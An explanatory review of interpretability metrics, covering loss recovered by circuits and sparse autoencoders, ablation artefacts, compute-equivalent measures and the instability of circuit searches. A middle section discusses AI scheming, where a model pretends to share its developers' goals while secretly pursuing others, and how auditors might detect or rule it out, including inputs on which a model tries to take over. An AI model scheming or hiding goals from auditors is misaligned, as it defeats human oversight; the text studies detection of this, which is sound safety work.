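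These two figures are consistent. With the illustrative values above, cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss by about 0.12, which is 1.8% of the distance to the baseline if zero ablation raises GPT-4's loss by about 6.8. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute figure because zero ablation damages the residual stream so much that even a very poor explanation can get a high score.

The 10% figure also overstates how good the explanation is, for two reasons. First, the autoencoder replaced activations at only one point, and the rest of GPT-4 ran as usual. Second, every feature counts as explained in this test, even if nobody knows what it means. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, acknowledges that many of the features were hard to interpret and that some were active with no clear pattern. If researchers had replaced the features with written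 descriptions and predicted the activations from those, the loss would probably have been higher still.

More features would help, but OpenAI thought that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of them. Larger models also seem harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues held the number of active features at 32 and found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features in the dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error. This counts against the hope, raised in the dialogue, that explanations which score badly on small models will naturally score better on large ones. How much we can learn about the model from the autoencoder's errors depends on whether its features are the right ones ("Is the remainder caused by features in superposition?").

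### Why 98 or 99%?

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Shlegeris argued that an explanation can recover most of the loss without covering anything that makes a model smart. GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's reduction in loss relative to a mean-ablated model. Most of that reduction comes from predicting spelling, grammar and common phrases, which both models can do. An explanation of GPT-4 that covered only the abilities it shares with GPT-2 small would therefore score well.

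His colleague Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if an explanation of GPT-4 recovers less than 98% of the loss on web text, measured from a unigram or bigram baseline, the explained model performs about as well as GPT-3.5 or worse. He said he should double-check the exact figure, and gave 99% as a rough target for large models. He feared that at 90%, researchers would only be explaining things that had never been a safety concern.

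Figures that OpenAI released three years later make his estimate look reasonable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives pretraining losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the same data, a difference of 0.08. If a word-frequency baseline's loss on that data were 4.0 higher than GPT-4's, an explanation of GPT-4 that scored 98% would have the same loss as GPT-3.5. If the baseline's loss were only 2.0 higher, the matching score would be 96%. This is only a rough check, because the data come from OpenAI's own code rather than the web.

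The same comparison works for newer models. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That loss is 0.15 below GPT-4's. With the same assumed baseline, an explanation of that model could recover 96% of the loss and still have a loss no better than that of GPT-4, which produced no such results.

Greenblatt worried mainly about what an unexplained part could contain. Scheming is when a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. To rule it out, an auditor needs to know that no part of the model does this, and any unexplained component might. Greenblatt thought that even an explanation covering everything might not be enough, because a huge program made of understandable pieces could still scheme through unforeseen interactions. Even if the research went well, he didn't expect it to lower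 his estimate of the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten.

An incomplete explanation can rule out scheming more easily if the scheming would involve many of the model's circuits. In the comments on the dialogue, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that if at least 1% of a model's circuits were involved, checking several hundred at random should normally be enough to find one. With 300 circuits, the chance of missing them all would be about 5%. This assumes that researchers can recognise a scheming circuit, and that the circuits they can analyse are a fair sample.

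Finding evidence of scheming is easier than ruling it out. Greenblatt thought that a successful method could find inputs on which a model would try to take over, and one such input would be informative even if the rest of the model remained unexplained. Shlegeris also doubted that there was a single threshold for ruling things out, and thought that the evidence for safety gradually strengthens as the explanation becomes more complete.

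### Narrow tasks and concentrated gains

Nanda called the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 "a compelling point" but didn't accept that explanations need to reach 99%. He thought explaining an important part of a behaviour, or the gist of it, could be useful. He also expected models to be full of small heuristics that interact in messy ways, so even a good account might not reach 99%.

His main reply was that most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. He cited *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which found that larger models predicted more tokens with almost no loss, though the models in that study were far smaller than GPT-3.5.

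An average improvement of 0.08 could mean that every correct token becomes about 8% more probable, or that one token in 40 rises from about 4% to about 90% probability while the others stay the same. In the second case, researchers could study only those tokens. But an average over web text doesn't show whether their explanation covers them. So if Nanda is right, an explanation that scores well below 98% could still capture what is new in GPT-4, and one with a higher score could still miss some of it.

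Arthur Conmy, who worked on the copy-suppression study, argued in the comments that an explanation's performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers are judging it on a specific narrow task. He added that if a dangerous ability appears suddenly in a new generation of models, a partial explanation of the new model could still include that ability, even if the explanation's average loss is as high as the older model's. For example, a damaged GPT-4 with the same loss as GPT-3.5 may still do things that GPT-3.5 cannot.

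Greenblatt agreed with the first point but doubted that the second would make much difference. His example was APPS, a set of programming problems. If GPT-4 solves 50% of the interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that solves 40% must contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. He expected such an explanation to be much harder to find than one that recovers 80% of the loss on web text, because writing a working program requires getting many things right at once. The multiplication pattern in Redwood Research's induction results also supports this view.

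Shlegeris proposed a similar test. Researchers would pick a task that a large model does far better than a small one, derive an explanation from the large model and add it to the small one. The explanation would pass if the small model then got 80% of the way to the large model's performance. Nanda suggested looking for a small circuit that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage when everything else is ablated. Shlegeris replied that researchers would also have to show that they had correctly described what the circuit does. He and Greenblatt expected the attempt to fail. Nanda was not very optimistic either, because factual knowledge is probably spread over many MLPs.

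Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, questioned whether the 99% standard was relevant to most work in the field. He guessed that most researchers don't rely on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, even if they sometimes say they do. He gave the example of a lie detector. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "humans believe this statement". If the two agree on every example researchers can label, a detector trained on those examples might pick up either one. Researchers with a rough understanding of the model could tell the two features apart, for instance by showing that one depends on features for social reasoning. Marks cited a similar success with an image classifier, which did better on new images after researchers switched off the attention heads most likely to respond to misleading features.

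Greenblatt found the idea reasonable but doubted that it would work without a fairly precise explanation. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth and have no clear way to separate them, or find that none of the features matches the model's notion of truth. He also suspected that the image task was easy enough that even crude changes to the network would not ruin the results. For Marks's purpose, the relevant measure is how well the resulting lie detector works on new cases, and researchers could learn little about that from the loss recovered on web text.

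### Problems with the compute equivalent

Calculating the compute equivalent takes a lot of work. Researchers need a series of smaller models trained in the same way, and a precise fit of the scaling law, because small errors in the exponent change the answer a lot. Supporters of the measure reply that the smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Outside researchers can use these smaller models when they are open, but they usually can't get the smaller versions of a commercial model.

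The result also depends on where researchers make the replacement. Replacing one attention layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction barely affects the loss. The effect is larger for an MLP and largest for the residual stream, which carries everything the earlier layers have computed. A high compute equivalent for an attention layer may therefore only mean that the model can do without that layer. Researchers could correct for this by also calculating the compute equivalent with the layer fully ablated and reporting how much of the difference the explanation recovers. They would then have to choose a baseline again, since fully ablating a layer could mean replacing its output with zeros or with its average.

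Reaching the same loss can also take very different amounts of compute, depending on how developers train. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared benchmark scores, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 recipe is about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 one. If matching a scrubbed model took 10% of the original model's training compute with the 2025 recipe, it would then take about 440% with the 2019 recipe.

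The choice of test text also matters. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, compares the company's training recipe with those of several open models by measuring how well each model predicts held-out text. Magic needed about 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro to reach the same loss on private code, and 127 times less on solutions to mathematics problems. Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, however, it needed 47 times less on code and only 15 times less on mathematics. An explanation could likewise have one compute equivalent on code and another on mathematics, even if researchers use the same series of comparison models for both.

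A developer's past models can't simply replace a series trained with a fixed recipe. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's published figures for 13 models on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A remainder of 0.02 on OpenAI's code would correspond to about eleven months of progress at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later one. The rate may have changed because OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research all at once while also scaling up its training runs, which *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) describes as the most natural explanation. If so, the models before and after the change belong on different scaling curves, and a curve fitted to all of them would give the wrong compute equivalent.

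Pretraining loss also does not reflect the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This stage can have a large effect on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An explanation of a model like o3 could therefore match nearly all of the pretraining compute without explaining any of what the later training added.

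The conversion also treats the whole remainder as missing knowledge. In the dialogue, Nanda suspected that some of the remainder comes from clumsy ablations. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might repair any damage from the ablation. If Nanda is right about a given test, the explanation covers more of the model than its compute equivalent suggests.

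## How much of the remainder comes from the ablation itself?

A large part of the remainder can come from the ablation itself. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced single components of GPT-2 small with fixed or random values on the IOI task. When they used average activations, only about a third of the median component's measured effect came from losing its information. The rest arose because the average passed misleading information to other parts of the model. Zero ablation and resampling ablation were even more misleading. The size of a remainder therefore depends on the ablation method as well as on the hypothesis.

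### How an ablation damages a model

A component may never produce its average activation. Suppose a head writes one of two opposite vectors, depending on which name comes first in the prompt. Their average is close to zero, which the head doesn't write on any real prompt. Training has only shaped how later layers respond to vectors that do occur, so their response to the average is partly arbitrary.

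Redwood Research gives the example of a model that estimates a number and answers too high whenever a certain module's output is at its average. Even if the module is irrelevant to the inputs under test, mean ablation worsens estimates that are already too high, which makes the module look important. It improves the score when the estimates are too low.

Mean ablation can also disturb components that researchers haven't ablated. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each head or MLP reads it. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, so ablating many heads tends to shrink the stream, and layer normalisation then divides it by a smaller number. If the size falls from 10 to 8, each unablated contribution reaches the next component 25% larger.

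Resampling largely avoids these problems, but the new activations carry another prompt's information. According to Li and Janson, the model may then process the current prompt as if it were the other one, or it may receive contradictory signals. No training text would have produced that combination of signals, so the activations in later layers can become incoherent.

Heads that normally cancel cause a further problem, which Neel Nanda raised in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary" and another subtracts 2, for a joint contribution of 1. Mean-ablating the second head might leave the full 3. If the second head is resampled instead, it may still subtract 2, but from the logit for a name in a different prompt. The IOI circuit contains heads that push in opposite directions, so a hypothesis that includes only some of them can score too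 high or too low.

Some ablations also make a component look less important than it is. In another of Redwood Research's examples, a model trained with random parts switched off learns to use a spare module whenever a certain module outputs zero. Zero ablation activates the spare, so the original module seems to do nothing. Resampling does not activate the spare, so performance drops. The example is deliberately artificial, but it illustrates one reason Redwood Research prefers resampling.

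Ablating most of a model can severely damage it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that after zero ablation of 71–95% of the edges, models with at least 410 million parameters had an accuracy of 0.5% or less. Zero ablation of whole components left accuracy at 35–90%, and mean ablation of edges left it at 14–68%. A test that used only zero ablation of edges would have made the hypothesis appear to explain almost none of the model's performance.

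### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for published circuits. They list six choices that researchers make when they design an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or into neurons
- whether to replace whole components, single edges or complete paths from input to output
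- which replacement values to use
- whether to treat each token position separately
- whether to corrupt a normal run or to restore normal activations in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Their main case was the 26-head IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left intact some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads to the Name Mover Heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, at the token positions the hypothesis specifies. In a post on their paper, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they report that the circuit's average score was then close to 150%, compared with the original 87%. The edge-level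 test is closer to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, but under it the circuit's behaviour was much further from the model's.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole heads. Scores also fell when each head or edge was either left intact at every token position or ablated at every position. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

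The circuit also scored higher when Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, and only about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that a small average still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, while a large one just removes the information. A larger averaging set may therefore explain part of the rise to 95.6% that Zhang and colleagues found for the same circuit in 2026.

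The score also depends on whether logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 100% because the averages are equal. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got a substantially higher score for the IOI circuit when they divided first. Prompts on which the full model hardly prefers either name can then produce percentages over 10,000%. The section "How stable is the measured remainder across prompts, seeds and datasets?" covers how much scores vary between prompts.

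Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in two other circuits. One performs the Docstring task, which is to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. Their hypothesis named particular positions, but they had resampled whole heads at every position. When Miller and colleagues took the positions into account, the circuit's score dropped sharply.

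The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under resampling, its accuracy was 0%. The replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Mean ablation of the whole model gave 33%, the same as guessing. The original study was only meant to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the 0% doesn't refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed the model's performance with either replacement, which supports the study's claim about the location.

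Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true circuit is known. One edge in this model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Earlier researchers searched for circuits with resampling but graded the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and their three search methods seemed to fail. When the search and the grading used the same kind of ablation, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

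Under zero ablation, a circuit for IOI must include whatever makes the model answer with a name at all, whereas under mean ablation over IOI-like prompts it only has to include the parts that determine which name the model gives. A gap between the two scores may come from this difference in what the circuit must explain, even if neither ablation damaged the model.

Later work has confirmed that scores depend on the replacement, but it has not confirmed that resampling is always the harshest choice. Zhang and colleagues tested four Docstring circuits, one found by hand and the others by automatic searches. ACDC goes through edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output, while EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients. The "optimal" column uses trained constants.

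| Docstring circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Two of the automatically found circuits did better with resampling than with mean ablation. The searches had used activations from counterfactual prompts, which may have favoured circuits that perform well with such activations, but the smaller ACDC circuit doesn't fit this explanation.

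The choice of replacement can also create or remove a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs used to find them than on other groups. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, so the paper attributes it to the resampled activations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether ranking GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one identifies the IOI circuit's backup heads. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

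Researchers have not settled on what should replace an ablated activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value for a component. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation, arguing that swapping activations between paired prompts can miss essential parts of a circuit. If a component's activation is the same for both prompts, the swap changes nothing, however much the model needs that component. The paper also acknowledges that satisfying even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder for its circuits than passing a mean-ablation test.

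### Separating missing information from misleading information

Li and Janson call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what a component had computed about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the information the replacement value passes to the rest of the model.

In a made-up example, a component carries the information about which of two names is correct, and the model gives that name a probability of 90%. Without this information, the best the model can do is give each name 50%. Li and Janson measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Here the divergence is 0.37. With resampling, the component has the right value half the time, when the divergence is zero, and the wrong value half the time, when it is 1.76. The average is 0.88, of which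 deletion accounts for 0.37 and spoofing for the other 0.51.

In a real model nobody knows in advance which value is least misleading, so Li and Janson search for it. Optimal ablation replaces component A's activation with the constant a* that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, A = a), M(x))]

M(x) is the original model's output on input x, M(x, A = a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the KL divergence, and E is the average over inputs. The researchers start with a at the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

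If the search finds the true minimum, the resulting gap can't be larger than the gap from zero, mean or resampling ablation. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, which can't do better than the best constant. Resampling draws its value at random, independently of the current input, so its gap is an average of the gaps that many constants would produce, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of them. None of these replacements contains information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference between the optimal gap and each of the others to spoofing.

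For the median head or MLP on IOI, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also gave the component ranking closest to the one from counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A good counterfactual prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, so its activations should cause few contradictions.

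Whole circuits showed a similar pattern. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuit with 1,000 edges under each kind of ablation. The best circuit's gap was 32% smaller under optimal ablation than under counterfactual prompts, 62% smaller than under mean ablation and 88% smaller than under resampling.

Li and Janson also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand with circuits found by automatic search. Under the other ablations, smaller automatic circuits had gaps 84–85% lower than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. On a second task, choosing a plausible end year for an event given its start year, the gap was 42% lower. They take this as evidence that the hand-built circuits were nearly right and that spoofing had inflated their remainders.

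The separation is less clear for a circuit than for a single component. Researchers may ablate thousands of edges and train all the constants together. The constants can't contain information about a particular prompt, but training can fit them to the task as a whole, for example by making names more likely in general or by rebalancing the remaining heads. Part of the improvement may then come from these adjustments.

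Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the remainder may come from the ablation itself. With optimal constants, the least damaging ablation, the hand-built IOI circuit did the task better than the full model. It gave the model's answer on nearly every prompt the model gets right, but on only 10.0% of those it gets wrong. Mean ablation reproduced 15.2% of the errors and resampling 40.6%, although resampling also lost about 9% of the right answers.

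How much of the remainder comes from the ablation also depends on the training target for the ablation constants. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains its constants to predict the correct text, while Li and Janson train theirs to match the original model. On prompts where the model is wrong, the benchmark's target favors constants that make the circuit's output differ from the model's.

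### Retraining the model around an explanation

Another way to reduce the damage is to let the rest of the model adjust to the replacement. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) replaced the activations at one layer of a Google Gemma 2 model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They froze the autoencoder and the model's original weights, then added a trainable correction to the weight matrices in later layers. Each corrected matrix computes Wx + ABx instead of Wx, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters. They trained A and B to match the original model's output probabilities.

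After training on 15 million tokens, the corrections closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss, depending on the autoencoder and the model. The remaining gap was between 0.01 and 0.17. It might have shrunk further with more training, because the corrections were still improving when training stopped. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smallest model scored 49.3% by itself, 44.2% with an autoencoder, and 45.8% after the correction.

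The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so the corrections can't restore information that the autoencoder has discarded. They can only change how the model uses what is left. They could undo a regular distortion, such as a feature that the autoencoder always makes too weak, and the original computation would then continue. Or the model could have learned to estimate the missing information from other features that tend to occur with it, which would be a new way of computing the same answer.

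Some of the evidence suggests that the adjustment repairs what the autoencoder damaged. Correcting only the first layer after the autoencoder achieved 88% of the improvement from correcting all later layers, which points to a fairly simple fix near the source of the damage. Chen and colleagues also found, on 500,000 tokens, that activations in the later layers were closer to the original model's after the adjustment than before. They conclude that the adjusted model's computation is closer to the original's. But the change was small, and training a model to match the original's outputs may bring its later activations closer even if the intermediate steps differ.

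Other results are harder to explain as a pure repair. The loss got worse on 37% of tokens, so the training exchanged some errors for others. The researchers also strengthened single features, such as one for Donald Trump, and measured how much this raised the probability the model gave to text on that subject. For all four features they tried, the effect was larger in the adjusted model. They count this as an advantage because it makes the model easier to steer, but it could also mean that the adjusted model relies on these features more than before. Comparing it with the original model's response to the same change, without an autoencoder, would help to test this.

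The experiment therefore shows that a third to a half of this remainder was avoidable without changing the explanation, but not that the explanation covers that much more of the original model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research normally studies a fixed model and that they haven't shown their method leads to more faithful circuits.

### Clumsy ablations or a wrong explanation?

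Nanda suspected that clumsy ablations cause part of the remainder, and he listed these kinds of damage when Shlegeris questioned that suspicion. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if an unexplained 50% contained a "genuinely different algorithm", but he thought any ablation pushes the model somewhat outside its normal range.

Li and Janson's results support Nanda on single components, where most of the measured effect was spoofing. The results don't settle the argument about circuits, because fitted constants, like retrained weights, can compensate for a wrong explanation as well as for a flawed test.

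A retraining experiment with two controls could separate the possibilities. Researchers would ablate everything outside the IOI circuit and train a small correction on ordinary text, leaving out anything resembling the IOI task. The model could then learn to cope with unusual activations but would have little chance to relearn the task. They would do the same for random circuits of equal size. If Nanda's explanation is right, the correction should close most of the gap for the proposed circuit and much less of it for the random ones. The repaired model should also respond like the original when researchers change a name or swap a head's activation. If the explanation is wrong, the gap should remain until researchers restore specific missing components.

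Zhang and colleagues did something close to the last step for the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Starting from the 26-head circuit, they searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the model's errors if restored, and they restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Restoring the selected heads therefore helped much more than just ablating less of the model.

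The additions also improved the circuit under resampling, although the researchers had chosen them under mean ablation. The circuit's agreement with the model's right answers rose from 91.4% to 97.7%, and the share of errors it reproduced rose from 40.9% to 60.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then traced part of what had been missing to some restored heads that read the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". The object has no role in the original hypothesis. When they replaced the information from the object's position with what those heads would have read from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. Such errors are too rare to account for much of the average remainder, but on those prompts the original hypothesis had left out something that influenced the answer.

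## How stable is the measured remainder across prompts, seeds and datasets?

When researchers repeat a circuit search on resampled prompts, the size of the remainder usually changes much less than the circuit does. Two searches can return circuits that share almost no edges but leave nearly the same remainder. A single figure, such as the 13% for the IOI circuit, doesn't show how much either the remainder or the circuit varies.

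Even for a fixed circuit, the measured remainder varies slightly from one sample of prompts to another, because it is an average over the sample. If the gap between model and circuit has a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts, the average gap has a standard error of 0.1 with 100 prompts and 0.01 with 10,000. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's logit difference on 100,000 prompts, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.46.

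The other kind comes from the search. Researchers choose the circuit's components using one set of prompts, and another set might have led them to a different circuit with a different remainder.

### Why the search is noisy

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this noise to single edges. To measure an edge's effect exactly, they replaced its activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt and recorded how much the model's score changed. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so they could do this only for that model. They used two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, which involves choosing a plausible end year for an event.

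An edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half its mean, even though the prompts came from the same distribution and the effect was measured exactly. Most automatic searches use a faster estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the score. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

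Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but the search then has to use a cutoff to decide which edges are in the circuit. Suppose the cutoff is an average effect of 0.20, and two edges have true averages of 0.21 and 0.19. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the search will often include the wrong one. A model with thousands of edges may have many such borderline edges, and each wrong choice changes the circuit without changing the remainder much.

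### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences with the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from a dataset, putting each one back before the next draw. A dataset of the original size made this way leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others. They ran the whole search on each new dataset using EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual prompt and the original prompt.

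They did this for GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet", for example, with "are" rather than "is". They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index and measured each circuit's error as the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.

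Across models and tasks, the circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561 and a mean error of 0.440. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The error was steadier than the set of edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits had a mean index of 0.67, and their error was 11% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Circuits in the Llama models were less stable, with indices between 0.33 and 0.42 on IOI and Greater-Than. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the search gets harder in larger models. But many of these circuits were tiny and did not work well. The one that EAP-IG found for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B had seven edges and disagreed with the model on 65% of prompts. Replacing two of seven edges lowers the index to 0.56. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement had a perfect index of 1.00, but it consisted of a single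 edge.

Part of the noise comes from the way EAP-IG estimates an edge's effect. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The true effect is 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 0.5 by the total change of 10 and gets 5.

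Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, corrected this by multiplying each step's gradient by the change in that step. They tested four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits from their method, CEAP, overlapped with each other about as much as those from EAP-IG, or more. CEAP did not consistently leave a smaller remainder, so the improvement was mostly in which edges the search picked.

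### Different circuits with the same remainder

Changing the search settings can matter more than changing the prompts. On Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama model, Méloux and colleagues varied how the search combines scores across prompts and which replacement activations it uses. One combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits had similar errors, 19% and 20%, but their Jaccard index was 0.086, which implies that they shared only three edges.

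On IOI in the same model, a six-edge circuit and a nine-edge circuit shared only one edge, but both had an error of 69%. Someone comparing only the remainders would have thought that the two searches agreed.

A low Jaccard index does not always mean that two circuits conflict. In Llama-3.2-1B, one search found 448 edges for IOI and another found seven. Their index was 0.016, but the published sizes imply that the larger circuit contained all seven edges of the smaller one. The searches also draw on a fairly small pool of edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits and the tenth most common in about 62%.

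For some purposes, the exact edges a search picks matter little. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B to find a direction in the model's activations that reduces toxic or sycophantic answers. Two searches on different examples gave circuits that overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The resulting directions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and they changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Each direction is an average over many features, so it does not depend much on any one edge.

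Coarse descriptions of a circuit are also more stable than fine ones. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports circuits for repeat detection in two protein sequence models, with five random seeds for each. In ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

A search can find nearly the same circuit every time. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs on image classifiers, and offers this as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. Its method also guarantees that the circuit stays stable under limited edits to the dataset. But the runs used the same collection of images, so the 0.973 does not show how much the circuits would change on images from a different collection.

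### Dividing by a score close to zero

Some of the variation comes from prompts on which the full model's score is close to zero, because dividing by it can give the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found. Here is a made-up example with four prompts, in which the empty circuit scores zero:

| Prompt | Full model's score | Circuit's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
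| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 9.1 | 8.6 | 0.95 |

The mean of the four ratios of circuit score to model score is 1.93, which suggests that the circuit scores nearly twice as high as the model, but the ratio of the summed scores is 0.95. The circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.4 on both the first and last prompts, but on the last prompt that difference is four times the model's score.

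The mean of the ratios is also very sensitive to which prompts are sampled. A bootstrap sample of these four prompts leaves out the last one about 32% of the time, and the mean is then 0.90. If the sample contains the last prompt twice, the mean is 2.95. The ratio of the sums changes less, from 0.90 to between 1.00 and 1.10.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem in real circuits. They searched for a separate circuit on each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, so a bad score could not come from averaging over prompts that need different circuits. They scored each circuit by how far its ratio was from 1, so zero was the best score. At about 826 edges, most circuits for prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]" scored close to zero, but one scored about 20. For the same prompt, a circuit with only 31 edges scored 0.27, and some larger ones scored about 80.

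The worst scores came from prompts on which the full model had almost no preference between the right and wrong verbs. Wu and colleagues found that the gap itself, before division, tended to be larger on prompts where the model's preference was strong. They conclude that the extreme scores come mostly from the division and do not mean the circuit failed badly.

The division is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak preference, the importance scores were also spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of a given size contained a smaller share of the total. Wu and colleagues suggest that as a preference gets stronger, the most important edges contribute much more while the rest hardly change. Their evidence, correlations across prompts, fits this account but does not prove it.

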